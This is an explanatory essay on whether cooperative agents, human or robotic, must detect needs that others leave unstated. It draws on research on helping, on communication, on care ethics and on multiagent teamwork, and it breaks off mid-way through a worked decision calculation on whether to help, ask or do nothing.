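# Whether cooperating agents must perceive needs that others do not state

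## Needs, signals and theory of mind

Cooperation is action by two or more agents that leaves them jointly better off than they would have been apart. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem of cooperation as one in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, with examples ranging from scheduling a meeting to preparing for a pandemic. One common obstacle is that an agent willing and able to help another does not know that the other needs anything. Psychologists, linguists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied how helpers learn what others need, and they disagree about whether a cooperative agent must be able to work this out for itself.

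Two warehouse robots, A and B, are carrying bins from the shelves to a packing station. B may be running low on battery but has sent no message about it. A is a few metres behind in the same aisle. It could take over B's bin, leave the charging dock free, or continue its own deliveries and later find B stalled across the aisle.

A need is a state of an agent that another agent's action could improve, whether or not the first agent knows of it or wants help. B's low charge counts as a need even if B's faulty gauge shows a full battery. This broad definition does not require feelings. Kendrick and Drew (2016) make a similar point in *Recruitment*, a study of how people get help in everyday interaction, about a man who has rolled a cigarette but has no light. They argue that saying he "needs" one points to a difficulty in a practical course of action, not to a psychological disposition.

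Dunfield's (2014) *A construct divided*, a review of how young children come to act on behalf of others, sorts needs into three kinds. An agent has an instrumental need when it struggles to complete something it is trying to do, such as reaching an object. It has an unmet material desire when it lacks a resource. Emotional distress is a negative, arousing emotional state. Dunfield pairs instrumental need with helping in the narrow sense, material desire with sharing, and distress with comforting. B's need is mostly instrumental, since it may not finish its delivery, but with two robots and one dock, charge is also a resource to divide. Emotional distress has no obvious counterpart in the warehouse.

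A helper who confuses different kinds of need will offer the wrong help. Dunfield gives the example of a person who is crying and whose stomach is rumbling. If they are crying from hunger, they need food, but if they are too upset to eat, they need support first. Each kind of need also requires the helper to assess something different about the other person (their goals, desires or emotions). Dunfield finds that children start to help, share and comfort at different ages, and that a child's record on one does not predict their record on another. Skill at noticing one kind of need is therefore weak evidence of skill at noticing the others.

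### Needs, wants and goals

An agent can need something it does not want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a child who learns tennis and thinks of it only as great fun. The instructor may still be benefiting the child, even if the child does not see the game as a benefit. The same article distinguishes what a good life consists in from the means to it. Battery charge is a means, worth having because it makes deliveries possible. If B has finished its last shift before the warehouse closes for good, a flat battery does no harm.

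A goal, by contrast, is a state that an agent acts to bring about. B's goal is to get the bin to the packing station. Recharging may not be one of its goals, especially if the gauge is wrong. Even toddlers seem to respect the difference. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* discusses an experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues in which toddlers opened the box that held an adult's toy, not the empty one that the adult was mistakenly trying to open.

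Some definitions of help stay closer to goals. Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, hold that what triggers help is the other's attempt to do something. They work in a logic where E<sub>a</sub>φ means that agent a brings it about that φ, and A<sub>b</sub>φ means that agent b tries to bring it about that φ. Successful help then amounts to

E<sub>a</sub>(A<sub>b</sub>φ → φ),

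that is, a sees to it that if b tries for φ, then φ comes about. One of their examples is a father who watches his one-year-old learn to use a spoon and steps in whenever the food misses the mouth. The father helps even at a meal where the child never misses, because he stands ready as a backup.

Bottazzi and Troquard do not require the agent being helped to consent to the help, or even to know about it. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela holds that one agent helps another only if the other accepts the contribution, so A could not help a B that knew nothing of A's efforts. Bottazzi and Troquard's account allows such help, but only with something B is attempting, such as getting the bin delivered. If B is not trying to recharge, recharging it would qualify only as a way of getting the bin delivered. The broader notion of need covers the flat battery directly, which suits a question about what agents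 might overlook, but it also allows A to act on needs that B would dispute.

### How a need becomes known

A cue is something observable that carries information about an agent but does not occur for that reason. B's wheels turn more slowly as its voltage drops, whether or not anyone is there to see it. A signal is a behaviour that occurs because of the information it gives to others, like an amber light that B flashes at low charge. Explicit communication sends messages over a channel whose purpose is to inform, such as speech or a data packet. Implicit communication works through ordinary actions that an agent chooses partly to inform an observer. For example, B might turn towards the dock earlier and more widely than it has to, so that A can see where it is going.

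B's slow crawl is a cue if the battery causes it, and a signal if B slows down so that A will notice. A may be unable to tell which it is, and may not need to if it is only trying to find out about the battery. The difference begins to matter once agents have reasons to mislead one another.

Dafoe and colleagues treat understanding other agents and communicating with them as separate capabilities. For a self-driving car, understanding includes working out whether a pedestrian hurrying along with a phone in hand is aware of the car. Communication includes telling other drivers that it is idling in a narrow car park because someone ahead is about to pull out. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) assumes that cooperation requires an exchange of information. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether agents must perceive unstated needs, because an agent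 can get information from seeing another's wheels turn slowly as well as from data packets.

Kendrick and Drew collected about 300 cases from video recordings of friends, relatives and colleagues speaking American and British English, and arranged the ways a person's need becomes known from most to least explicit. The most explicit is a request, as when the man with the cigarette asks whether anybody has a lighter. The next is a report of a difficulty. A woman complains about having to eat her dinner in front of the researchers' camera, and a housemate offers to turn it off. A "trouble alert" is less explicit still, since it shows that something is wrong but not what. A man trying to sign a form on his knee says "oh god", and his friend looks over, sees the problem and holds out a stack of papers to press on.

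Sometimes only a person's body shows that they are having trouble. A student tilts his head to make sense of a picture that is upside down from where he sits, and the woman with the book holds it up for him. In the most extreme cases, people help before anything has gone wrong. A phone rings in the next room, its owner gets up from a board game, and another player begins to move her chair out of the way about half a second before the owner apologises.

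Of these methods, only a request puts the other person under an obligation. The others create an opportunity to help but leave the helper to work out the remedy, which a request specifies. A request can reveal less about the trouble itself, though, since someone who asks for matches hasn't said what the problem is. Visible signs of trouble also don't bring help if nobody is looking. At a barbecue in the recordings, a woman frowns, puts her hand to her chin and searches for a lighter while everyone else faces the other way, and she finds it herself. Another woman rubs her lip just as her friend turns away, and has to ask for the moisturiser.

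On this evidence, asking is not a second-best method either. In *The putative preference for offers over requests*, Kendrick and Drew (2014) found that their corpus did not support the claim that offers are preferred in conversation and requests dispreferred. However, the people in the 2016 recordings knew one another and were at ease, and strangers might anticipate each other's troubles less well.

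A need is unstated if the agent that has it has not sent a message meant to convey it. Requests and reports state a need, while a tilted head does not. An "oh god" is a borderline case, since the speaker may or may not intend anyone to hear it. B could be more or less explicit about its need. It could ask A to take the bin, broadcast its charge level and leave A to work out the rest, sound an error tone, or just move slowly. It could also set off at normal speed on a delivery too long for its battery, and A would have to foresee that B would stall.

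### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to another agent and to predict its behaviour from them. With it, A can infer that B aims to reach the packing station, wrongly believes its charge will last, and will therefore drive past the dock. A could instead follow a crude rule that any robot below a certain speed has a flat battery. A would then detect many needs without considering B's beliefs, but would miss a robot that sets off at full speed on a trip too long for its charge.

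There is also a possibility between these two. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) asks what someone could represent that would let her track, within limits, what others perceive, know and believe, including their false beliefs. It argues that discoveries in developmental, cognitive and comparative psychology call for less obvious answers as well as the obvious one, that she represents those states themselves, and it constructs a simpler system that can do some of this tracking. If this is right, theory of mind comes in degrees, and sweeping statements about its importance become hard to apply. For example, Noba's teaching text *Theory of Mind* suggests that without it there would probably be no cashiers, credit cards or payment. That may well be true of the full human ability, but it does not settle how much of the ability A needs in order to notice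 a struggling robot.

### The perception condition

The perception condition requires that a cooperative agent be able to detect another's need even when the other does not state it. The condition concerns an ability, so A can still meet it when B announces its charge level and A has nothing to detect. It does not specify a method, so either the crude rule or a theory of mind might satisfy it. A sensible version must also assume that the need has some effect outside B, because no observer could detect a low battery that had none.

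The clearest precursor of the perception condition is Batson's (2009) account of empathic concern, the sympathy or tenderness that people feel for someone in need. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* traces this feeling to two antecedents, perceiving the other as in need and valuing the other's welfare for its own sake. The first antecedent is weaker than the perception condition, because someone who learned of needs only from what others told them could still satisfy it. In a reply to the primatologist Frans de Waal, Batson gives two examples of people for whom we can feel concern without sharing their feelings: an unconscious accident victim and a friend who tells us that she has just lost her job. The friend states her need and the accident victim cannot, but Batson treats both as cases of empathic concern.

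In one of Batson's own experiments, the participants never saw the one in need. Undergraduate women read a newspaper piece about a volunteer who was helping Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Some read that Kayla was a student like themselves, and others that she was a three-year-old child, a dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. Batson takes the pattern as a sign that concern for strangers grows out of parental care. It also shows that knowing about an injury does not determine how concerned people are, although readers may have thought the broken leg was worse for the child than for the student.

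*An additional antecedent of empathic concern* (2007) reports two experiments on valuing. In the first, the experimenters varied how much participants valued a person in need and whether they took that person's perspective. Valuing and perspective taking each independently increased empathic concern, which in turn increased helping. In the second, the experimenters varied only valuing, and participants who valued the person more also took that person's perspective more. Perceiving and valuing are therefore less separate in practice than in theory, since people who care about someone also seem to consider that person's situation more closely. *The effect of conversation on altruism* adds that people who dislike someone can even enjoy being aware of that person's plight.

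Even if A detects that B is in trouble and gives some weight to how B fares, A must still know what would help and be able to do it. Slow wheels can mean a flat battery or a jammed axle, so the right help may be unclear, and A cannot help with a flat battery if the only dock is out of order. Dunfield regards recognising the problem, determining its cause and being motivated to act as necessary but not sufficient for helping. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley divided the perceptual part further in their model of emergencies. As CNM's psychology textbook presents the model, a bystander must first notice the event and then interpret it as an emergency, and responsibility, know-how and action come only after that.

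Perceiving a need matters for selfish helpers too. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, distinguish three motivational paths to helping. People may help to gain rewards or avoid punishments, to relieve their own distress at another's suffering, or out of empathy, for the other's sake. All three paths begin with perceiving a need. In each, the person weighs the benefits of helping against the drawbacks before acting, so even an altruist may decide not to help. But the model covers only goal-directed action, so it excludes an organism that benefits another by reflex, and perhaps also a robot whose routing rules keep the dock free for whoever arrives.

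There are three positions on whether cooperating agents must perceive unstated needs. The first is that they must, because an agent that cannot detect such needs will fail others who are unable or unwilling to speak up, and so is not fully cooperative. The second is that the agent in need should state what it lacks so that others can respond without guessing. Similarly, a list by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson, cited in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), includes making one's own state and intentions transparent among the marks of an effective agent in joint activity. The third is that agents can cooperate without perceiving unstated needs or stating their own. *Local Minima Drive Communications in Cooperative Interaction* (2023) models agents that share an intention and complete a joint task without communicating, provided that certain conditions hold, including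 that each agent can observe the goal.

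## The case that a cooperative agent must perceive unstated needs

Defenders of the perception condition argue that requiring A to respond only to stated needs would excuse it from helping in many of the cases where B most needs help. This simpler condition may seem sufficient because B could tell A that its battery is low, but defenders add that A could not even understand B's statements without some ability to work out what B has in mind.

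The claim that a cooperative agent must perceive unstated needs has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, an agent that cannot perceive unstated needs cannot cooperate. This is false if any two agents manage to cooperate without the ability. In the weak version, the ability lets an agent cooperate in more situations, because it can respond to needs it detects as well as those it is told about. This is true as long as the agent can detect at least one unstated need that it can do something about. How many it can detect depends on how well it can infer needs from cues, which the simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) had to learn to do.

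### Agents that cannot say what they need

Some agents, like Batson's unconscious accident victim, cannot produce messages. Others have no channel in common. Two robots from different manufacturers may both transmit constantly without receiving each other's messages. An agent may also be unaware of its need. If B's gauge is faulty, B may mistakenly report a full battery. If A acted only on statements, it would accept that report even while B moved very slowly in front of it.

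Michael Tomasello (2021), in *Communicating Without Conventions*, gives two examples of people who do not know that they need anything. A man in a hotel lobby drops a piece of paper while searching his coat pockets, and Tomasello points to it for him. Another man, talking in a queue with his back to the front, does not notice that the line has moved until someone further back points to the gap. Neither man could have asked for help. In both cases the help was information, which the helper could give only after noticing the problem. Tomasello regards informing others of useful things as one of the basic human motives for communicating, and even infants who cannot yet talk point things out in this way.

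These are clear cases of helping, so a condition that leaves them out is too narrow. It could be widened to include needs that others report on the agent's behalf, but someone would still have to perceive those needs first. For example, a passer-by can call an ambulance for the accident victim, and a sensor in the warehouse floor could report that B has slowed down. The ambulance crew then responds to a stated need, but the passer-by had to notice the victim before calling.

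The rescue weakens the argument, though. The argument now establishes only that somebody must perceive a need when the agent that has it cannot report it. A group may need only a few members who can detect unstated needs, while everyone else acts on their reports. If every agent in the group can talk and knows its own condition, the argument gives no reason to think any of them needs the ability.

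### Understanding a message

A more ambitious argument starts from the case that looks worst for the perception condition, where B states its need plainly. Even then, A has to work out what B means. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of what this involves. As *Saying, meaning, and implicating* explains it, a speaker who means something has a "reflexive" intention, part of which is that her hearer recognise that very intention. She succeeds in communicating if he does. Nobody could communicate, in this sense, with a hearer who could not recognise intentions.

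Tomasello's *Origins of Human Communication* connects the cooperative structure that Grice found in communication to the unusually cooperative way humans interact. In a review of Tomasello's account, Jacobs describes the adult form of this communicative skill as recursive intention reading, as when someone thinks that another person wants him to know something. On this account, young children communicate cooperatively in at least a rudimentary way.

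In his 2021 essay, Tomasello concentrates on pointing because a pointing finger has no conventional meaning. He borrows Wittgenstein's observation that pointing to a piece of paper looks the same as pointing to its shape or its colour. The recipient has to work out what the person pointing wants him to attend to (the referential intention) and what he should know, do or feel as a result (the social intention). When a man in a bar points to his empty shot glass, the bartender understands that he wants another drink. If the two were friends from Alcoholics Anonymous, the same gesture might mean that he had lasted an hour without a drink.

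People choose between such readings by relying on common ground, which is what they both know and know that they both know. Suppose Ann points across a park to where an ice-cream seller, a jogger and Beth's secret lover are standing. If Ann has no idea about the affair, and the two have talked about how much they like ice cream, Beth will think about what Ann knows and look at the ice-cream seller, even though her lover matters most to her.

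Tomasello also reports that great apes often fail at a task that looks much easier, using a human's pointing to find hidden food. When the human points to the right bucket, the ape often follows the direction of the finger and then picks a bucket at random. If the human instead reaches for the bucket, as though competing for it, the ape immediately infers that it contains food. Human infants understand helpful pointing from about 12 to 14 months. Tomasello concludes that apes understand the human's intention to get into the bucket but not the intention to inform them about it.

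If he is right, even a pointing finger is of little use to a recipient who cannot tell why someone is pointing. An agent that responds only to stated needs would therefore still require considerable theory of mind, and replacing perception with communication would simplify the agent less than it seems to. But the ape experiments also show that inferring a goal from an action is a separate skill from understanding a message, since the apes can do the former but not the latter. Defenders of the perception condition need it to be true that any agent that understands messages can also detect unstated needs, and this does not follow. A speaker shapes her message so that her hearer will understand it, whereas B's slow wheels are not meant to inform A. A could interpret every request correctly and still miss a robot in trouble that had sent none. Recognising intentions would not reveal B's flat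 battery either, if B did not intend to recharge.

### Theory of mind in a talking game

If people use theory of mind to understand each other's messages, those who are better at it should do better at tasks that require talking. Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *It Is Not All About You*, tested this with 175 pairs of students who did not know each other and played a game over Zoom with their cameras off. One player saw four symbols and described them. The other saw 48 symbols in six columns, looked for the one column that contained all four, and told the first player what order to click them in. That column always held at least two nearly identical symbols, such as crescent moons facing left and right, so a vague description could easily mislead. Each pair played 80 rounds and swapped roles after every ten, while the time limit fell from 44 seconds to 12.

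On a different day, the players took a theory-of-mind test, in which they watched a film in 46 short clips and answered questions about what the characters felt, thought and intended. They also took a test of abstract reasoning. Pairs made fewer errors when either player had a higher theory-of-mind score, and the two players' scores together accounted for 5.4% of the variance in errors. Reasoning scores did not predict errors. After adjusting for reasoning, pairs in which both players had high theory-of-mind scores clicked the symbols in the wrong order in 9.8% of rounds, compared with 14.0% for pairs in which both had low scores. Mixed pairs did not differ reliably from either group.

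Theory-of-mind scores predicted errors but not how many rounds a pair got right. The two measures could differ because a round could also end when time ran out, which happened in roughly two out of five rounds. Markiewicz and colleagues call the effect on errors small and suggest that theory of mind may contribute only a little to this kind of cooperation. They also mention verbal fluency, which they did not measure, as a possible contributor.

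However, the small effect is weak evidence against Grice's view. Scores on the film test ranged from 22 to 44 out of 46, so all the participants had some theory of mind, and the study could not test how someone without any would do. The game also provides little evidence about unstated needs, because the players knew from the start that each needed information from the other and could ask for it.

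### Signals that work without mind-reading

Some signals work without anyone recognising an intention, which is a bigger problem for the argument from understanding. Tomasello himself describes primate calls this way. He regards them as basically hardwired, and says callers broadcast them to every animal nearby without adjusting to who is listening. Other animals learn about food or predators from these calls even though the caller is not trying to inform them.

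A could learn of B's low battery in a similar way. Suppose B transmits a code whenever its charge falls below 10%, and A has a rule to take over the bin of any robot that transmits the code. B's delivery gets finished, and A does not get stuck behind a stalled robot. A needs no idea of what B believes or wants. If A can also detect a low battery only through the code, the two robots cooperate without A perceiving any unstated need, and the strong claim is false.

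Some philosophers doubt that Grice's account fits even human conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* sketches two alternatives, one based on the functions of expressions and the other on the social norms that govern their use. Bart Geurts has criticised the idea that to communicate is to try to convey a mental state to someone who recognises the attempt. Downes (2019), in *What’s wrong with Gricean pragmatics*, is inclined to agree, and thinks communicating is more like making a move in a game. A player who knows the rules can respond correctly to a move, whatever her opponent has in mind.

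Tomasello argues that people had to be able to communicate without conventions before they could create any, since they can only make a convention out of something they can already do. Human languages may well have begun this way. But engineers can install a code in two robots that have never improvised a gesture, so the history of human language does not settle what A and B need.

A fixed code fails when a need arises that its designers did not foresee. For example, B's bin might leak when the code has no message for leaks. B could stop beside the puddle, or send the low-battery code while driving in circles, and A would have to work out why. To do that, A seems to need something like the inference Grice described. The argument from understanding is therefore strong for agents that communicate about whatever comes up, as people do in ordinary language, but weak for agents with a short list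 of signals and a matching list of needs.

### The cost of saying everything

People who work together leave a great deal unsaid. Tomasello observes that the more two people share, the less they have to express. A dentist can point to an instrument without adding that she wants it, because her assistant takes this for granted. She can even hold out her hand, and the assistant, who knows the procedure, will choose the right instrument. If she had to spell out each request, the treatment would take much longer.

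Conventional software cannot fill such gaps. The user has to specify each step because the program has no information about what the steps are for. Someone who emails a report to a colleague doesn't add that the colleague should receive it. If the address turned out to be out of date, a human assistant would look up the new one, but a simple mail program returns an error message, and the user has to find the address herself. She would have to specify much less if the program could work out what she was trying to achieve.

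Stating everything also burdens the recipients. If ten robots each monitor twenty things that might go wrong and report all of them to one another at every update, each robot receives 180 reports per update, nearly all of them about things that are fine. B could report only what is relevant to A, but then B would have to model A to know what A can help with, instead of A modelling B.

How much this matters depends on the agents. Robots on a fast network can handle 180 numbers easily, while ten people in a kitchen could not keep announcing everything they might need. Leaving a need unstated is worthwhile only if the effort of inferring it, plus the expected loss from guessing wrong, is less than the effort of communicating it. Asking for a lighter takes almost no effort, which may be one reason the people in Kendrick and Drew's recordings did it so readily. This kind of comparison can support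 the weak claim where communication is difficult and mistakes do little harm, but it cannot show that cooperation is impossible without perceiving unstated needs.

The dentist's assistant also has an easier job than an agent that must detect a need unprompted. The dentist's outstretched hand is already a message, and the assistant only has to fill in the rest from knowledge the two built up earlier. Noticing unprompted that the dentist is about to run out of gauze would be a better example of perceiving an unstated need.

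### Attentiveness as a moral demand

The ethics of care approaches morality by starting from people's responsibilities to particular others who depend on them. Its supporters see noticing needs as more than a convenient means to helping. In *Moral Boundaries*, the political theorist Joan Tronto (1993) uses a four-phase account of care that she developed with Berenice Fisher. The first phase, "caring about", is perceiving that there is a need for care, and its moral quality is attentiveness. Someone must then take responsibility for the need, give the care, and see how the other person receives it.

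On this view, a person who overlooks a neighbour's distress cannot excuse herself just by saying that nobody told her. If cooperation required responding only to stated needs, the neighbour would have to speak first, and he may be too ashamed or too ill to do so. Requiring attentiveness puts the burden on those who can help.

Attentiveness requires more than the perception condition does, however, because an attentive agent must use the ability as well as have it. A might be able to judge other robots' batteries very well and never look. Attentive people also ask questions and listen to the answers. Tronto notes that disabled people may want to take charge of meeting their own care needs, and may expect their carers to respect their wishes. A carer who trusted her own perception over what they told her would be failing them. She must be able to tell when something might be wrong, but often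 only well enough to know when to ask.

Tronto also thinks caring implies doing something. If someone claimed to be worried about world hunger and did nothing about it, we would think he did not know what he was talking about. Perceiving a need does not guarantee action in artificial agents either. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026), access to its partner's state was not enough to make a simulated agent help.

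According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, critics accuse care ethics of parochialism and ambiguity, among other faults. Both charges apply to attentiveness. Nearby needs are easier to notice, so people who help wherever they notice a need may neglect strangers who could only have reached them by letter. Nobody can attend to every need, and a general duty to be attentive does not specify which needs a person may overlook.

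Even if attentiveness is a duty, agents can cooperate without fulfilling it. Two traders who exchange grain for tools may both benefit while noticing nothing about each other beyond the terms of the deal. Defenders of the perception condition could answer that whether an agent is cooperative depends on how it behaves across many situations. On this view, a trader who notices the other's broken cart wheel is more cooperative than one who doesn't. That is plausible, but showing that the first trader is more cooperative supports only the weak claim.

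## The case that needs should be stated

Some people think agents should cooperate by asking what others need and stating their own needs. They can agree that a trader who notices a broken cart wheel is more useful than one who doesn't. But they think the trader should ask the cart's owner whether he wants help, and that an owner who knows he needs help should say so. People often guess wrong about what others need, and even when they guess right, the others may not want anyone to act on it.

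### Guessing and asking

Most people believe they can understand someone better by imagining themselves in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people online to predict the results of experiments that tested this belief. About 68% expected participants who tried to take another's perspective to judge that person more accurately than participants with no special instructions. Across the 25 experiments, trying to take another's perspective did not consistently improve accuracy.

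In the first 15 of the 25 experiments, participants judged strangers by naming the emotion in a photograph of a face or posture, telling real smiles from fake ones, or trying to spot lies in videos. Those told to put themselves in the other person's shoes reported trying harder to do so and took longer to answer, but they did slightly worse than the control group (d = −0.26, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations). In the next nine, participants predicted things about a romantic partner or someone they had just met, such as which jokes or activities the other would like. Perspective taking did not help there either. The pooled effect across all 25 experiments was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to −0.13. Results varied, and perspective taking clearly improved accuracy in one of the fake-smile experiments, so the evidence that it reduces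 accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it brings no reliable gain.

The last experiment compared perspective taking with asking in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree, on a seven-point scale, with 20 statements such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits". Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent five minutes asking the partner about all the statements, or about half of them. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to turn what they heard into a number.

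| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about all 20 statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Wrote about the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |

Asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but on another measure, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, the writers did reliably worse than the control group.

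Predictors were poor judges of their own accuracy. On average they thought they had 13.71 answers right when they had 6.20, and those who had asked were not reliably more confident than those who hadn't. A helper who plans to ask only when unsure will seldom ask if wrong guesses feel as certain as right ones.

The experiments do not rule out that people learn something by observing one another. The control groups were also guessing, and they did better than chance, which would get about three statements out of 20 right. The extra effort of imagining did not improve accuracy. Asking also had an advantage that it would not always have with needs, because the partner's own report counted as the correct answer. Eyal and colleagues accept that people may lie or not know their own minds.

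In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants guessed how someone felt about a series of pictures. Without asking the person anything, participants who saw the pictures guessed much more accurately than those who watched the person's face. Similarly, A might learn more about B's battery from the length of B's route than from how B moves.

### Authority over one's own needs

Correctly perceiving someone's need does not always justify acting on it. Suppose a man recovering from a stroke is slowly buttoning his shirt, and a visitor reaches over and does it for him. The visitor is right that he is struggling, but he may want the practice or simply prefer to dress himself.

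One reason to ask him is that he probably knows more than the visitor about what he is trying to do. Another is that the decision is his, even if he judges badly. Paternalism is interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good, and a visitor who buttons the shirt without asking risks it, even if she is kind. If she asks, he can refuse. The second reason would hold even if she knew perfectly what would benefit him, because that knowledge would not give her the right to decide.

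This argument supports asking before helping, but not waiting for him to speak first. The visitor respects his authority just as well by offering help, and to offer it she must notice the buttons. The argument also does not apply to someone who cannot answer, such as the unconscious accident victim, whose wishes a helper has to guess.

### Help that goes beyond the request

Unrequested help can cause trouble among robots too, even though it cannot offend them. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) classifies help by how it compares with the request. Suppose robot B asks robot A to take B's bin to the packing station by the main aisle. A gives literal help if it does exactly that, and overhelp if it also delivers the next bin on B's list. In critical help, A achieves the result B wanted by different means, such as taking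 a side aisle. Critical overhelp combines overhelp and critical help, so A would deliver both bins by the side aisle. In hyper-critical help, A serves a goal or interest that B had not taken into account, and does not fully carry out the request. For example, A might leave the bin where it is and push B to the charging dock.

All of these can lead to conflict even though A only wants to help. A may know just one part of a larger plan. If a third robot is already on its way to collect the next bin, A's overhelp wastes a journey, and the two robots may get in each other's way at the shelf. B may also know that A's action will not have the result A expects, for instance because the side aisle is closed. Or B may object that A had no permission to change the task, which Falcone and Castelfranchi think is a particular problem in organisations, where agents have different roles.

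They still think a real collaborator should be able to oppose a request that is useless or would damage the asking agent's other goals. They expect most of these conflicts to end quickly, because the asking agent usually expects some initiative and has at least implicitly allowed it. Requests also leave some decisions to the agent that receives them. For example, B may not know which aisles are clear and so ask A only to get the bin to the station, in which case A must choose the route.

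The risk of overhelp is still a good reason for A to check before departing from a request. It is a weaker reason for A to wait for a request before doing anything, since A can ask about the next bin as easily as deliver it.

### Sharing on demand

Some societies rely on requests for much of their giving. In 1993 the anthropologist Nicolas Peterson introduced the term "demand sharing" for giving in response to a direct demand. It challenged the picture of foragers as hunters who generously hand out meat unprompted, since recipients initiate many transfers. The practice is not tied to hunting. Peterson's *On the persistence of sharing* examines why sharing has continued in Indigenous Australian households long after people stopped living by hunting and gathering. Some apes also give mainly on request.

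Under demand sharing, a hunter doesn't have to work out who is hungriest, because those who want meat come and tell him. They do have to know that he has some, so the people in need must be observant, rather than the hunter. Demands are also an imperfect guide to need, because someone who has just eaten can make one, while someone who is shy or has quarrelled with the hunter may go without meat.

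Foragers also share in ways other than responding to demands. McConvell (2019), in *'Demand sharing' and more subtle language choice etiquettes for resource sharing*, cites a nineteenth-century account of how the Kurnai of Victoria shared out cuts of game according to categories of kin. If a rule already assigns someone a cut, she need not ask for it, and the hunter need not notice that she is hungry. McConvell also compares blunt demands with subtler ways in which people negotiate over meat through their choice of language. In Arnhem Land in 2002 and 2003, successful Kuninjku hunters went to great lengths to get game to relatives who lived far away and had made no explicit demand.

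Demand sharing is therefore good evidence that requests can support a great deal of cooperation over many years. It does little to show that the people involved could cooperate without perceiving unstated needs, because they can perceive them and sometimes give without being asked.

### Telling a partner that the goal is lost

In demand sharing, the recipient is free not to ask. Members of a team may have less freedom to keep quiet. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two AI researchers who worked on the logic of intention, argued that a duty to inform one another is part of what makes a group of agents a team. Their theory of joint intention relies on mutual belief. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. In outline, A and B have a joint persistent goal to bring about p if:

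1. they mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that both of them want p to become true; and
3. they mutually believe that each has a "weak goal" regarding p, and will go on doing so until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that the reason for pursuing p has gone.

An agent has a weak goal regarding p if it is still trying to achieve p, or if it has privately concluded that p is achieved, impossible or pointless and now aims to make this mutually believed.

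Suppose two robots, A and B, are carrying a shelf that is too heavy for either alone, and B discovers that its battery will fail before they arrive. No other robot is free and there is nowhere to recharge, so they cannot succeed. B could give up a private goal without telling anyone, but because this goal is joint, B must try to bring about a mutual belief that the goal cannot be achieved, which would normally mean telling A. Otherwise A might go on holding up its end of the shelf. Likewise, an agent that learns that a joint goal has been achieved must try to make that mutually believed rather than just leave.

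Under Cohen and Levesque's theory, A has good reason to expect B to report a problem that affects their joint work, so A does not have to monitor B's battery. But B's duty to report covers only the status of the joint goal. If B can finish the job but will wear out its motor doing so, B need not mention the motor. Two robots making separate deliveries have no joint goal, so neither has to report anything to the other. The duty also does not require a message if the shelf snaps in front of both robots and each can see that the other saw it, because they already have the mutual belief they need.

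### When messages cost nothing

David Pynadath and Milind Tambe developed a mathematical model, the communicative multiagent team decision problem, for comparing teams that can talk with teams that can't. At each step, every agent observes something about the world, may send a message and then acts. The team receives a single reward that depends on the state of the world and everyone's actions, minus any penalty for sending messages. Pynadath and Tambe asked how hard it is to determine whether the team has a plan that would earn at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps.

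The hard cases are those in which no agent sees everything. Suppose robots A and B each make one of two possible observations at every step, for ten steps. Without messages, each robot's plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations the robot might have made so far. There are 2,046 such sequences (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), so with two actions to choose from, each robot has 2<sup>2046</sup> possible plans, and the best plan for A depends on which plan B follows.

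If messages are free, the robots can report every observation to each other and choose their actions as though they were one agent. This can't make their best plan worse, because they could always ignore the reports. It can also make planning much easier. When the robots' observations together reveal the full state of the world, the problem without messages is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. With free messages, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. When the combined observations leave some uncertainty, free messages still help, but the problem remains hard (PSPACE-complete).

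Free messages don't make planning any easier or harder when every agent can already see the whole state, or when none can see anything. If sending messages carries a penalty, the worst case is as hard as having no messages, partly because the agents must also plan when to speak. Pynadath and Tambe used a simulated helicopter mission to examine the joint-intention rule that a team member should always report success. An escort helicopter destroyed an enemy radar, and a transport could then safely fly faster if it knew the radar was gone. Always reporting worked well when the penalty was small, but it was wasteful when the penalty was large and the transport would probably see the result for itself.

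These results support a policy of telling others everything when sending messages carries almost no penalty. They do not show that agents could stop observing, because agents tell each other what they observe. The model also gives the whole team the same reward, so no agent gains by lying. As Dafoe and colleagues point out, trust and deception become problems when agents' interests only partly align.

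### Whether to help, ask or do nothing

Communicating takes most agents at least some time, so whether they should help at once or ask first depends on how sure they are that the other agent needs help. Suppose that A's help is worth 10 if B needs it and nothing if B doesn't, and takes effort equivalent to 4 either way. Asking takes effort equivalent to 0.5 and always gets a true answer. Let p be A's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that B needs help.

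If A helps without asking, the expected value is 10p − 4. If A asks first, it loses 0.5 and then helps only if the answer is yes. It gains 10 − 4 = 6 by helping, so the expected value of asking is 6p − 0.5. The value of doing nothing is 0.

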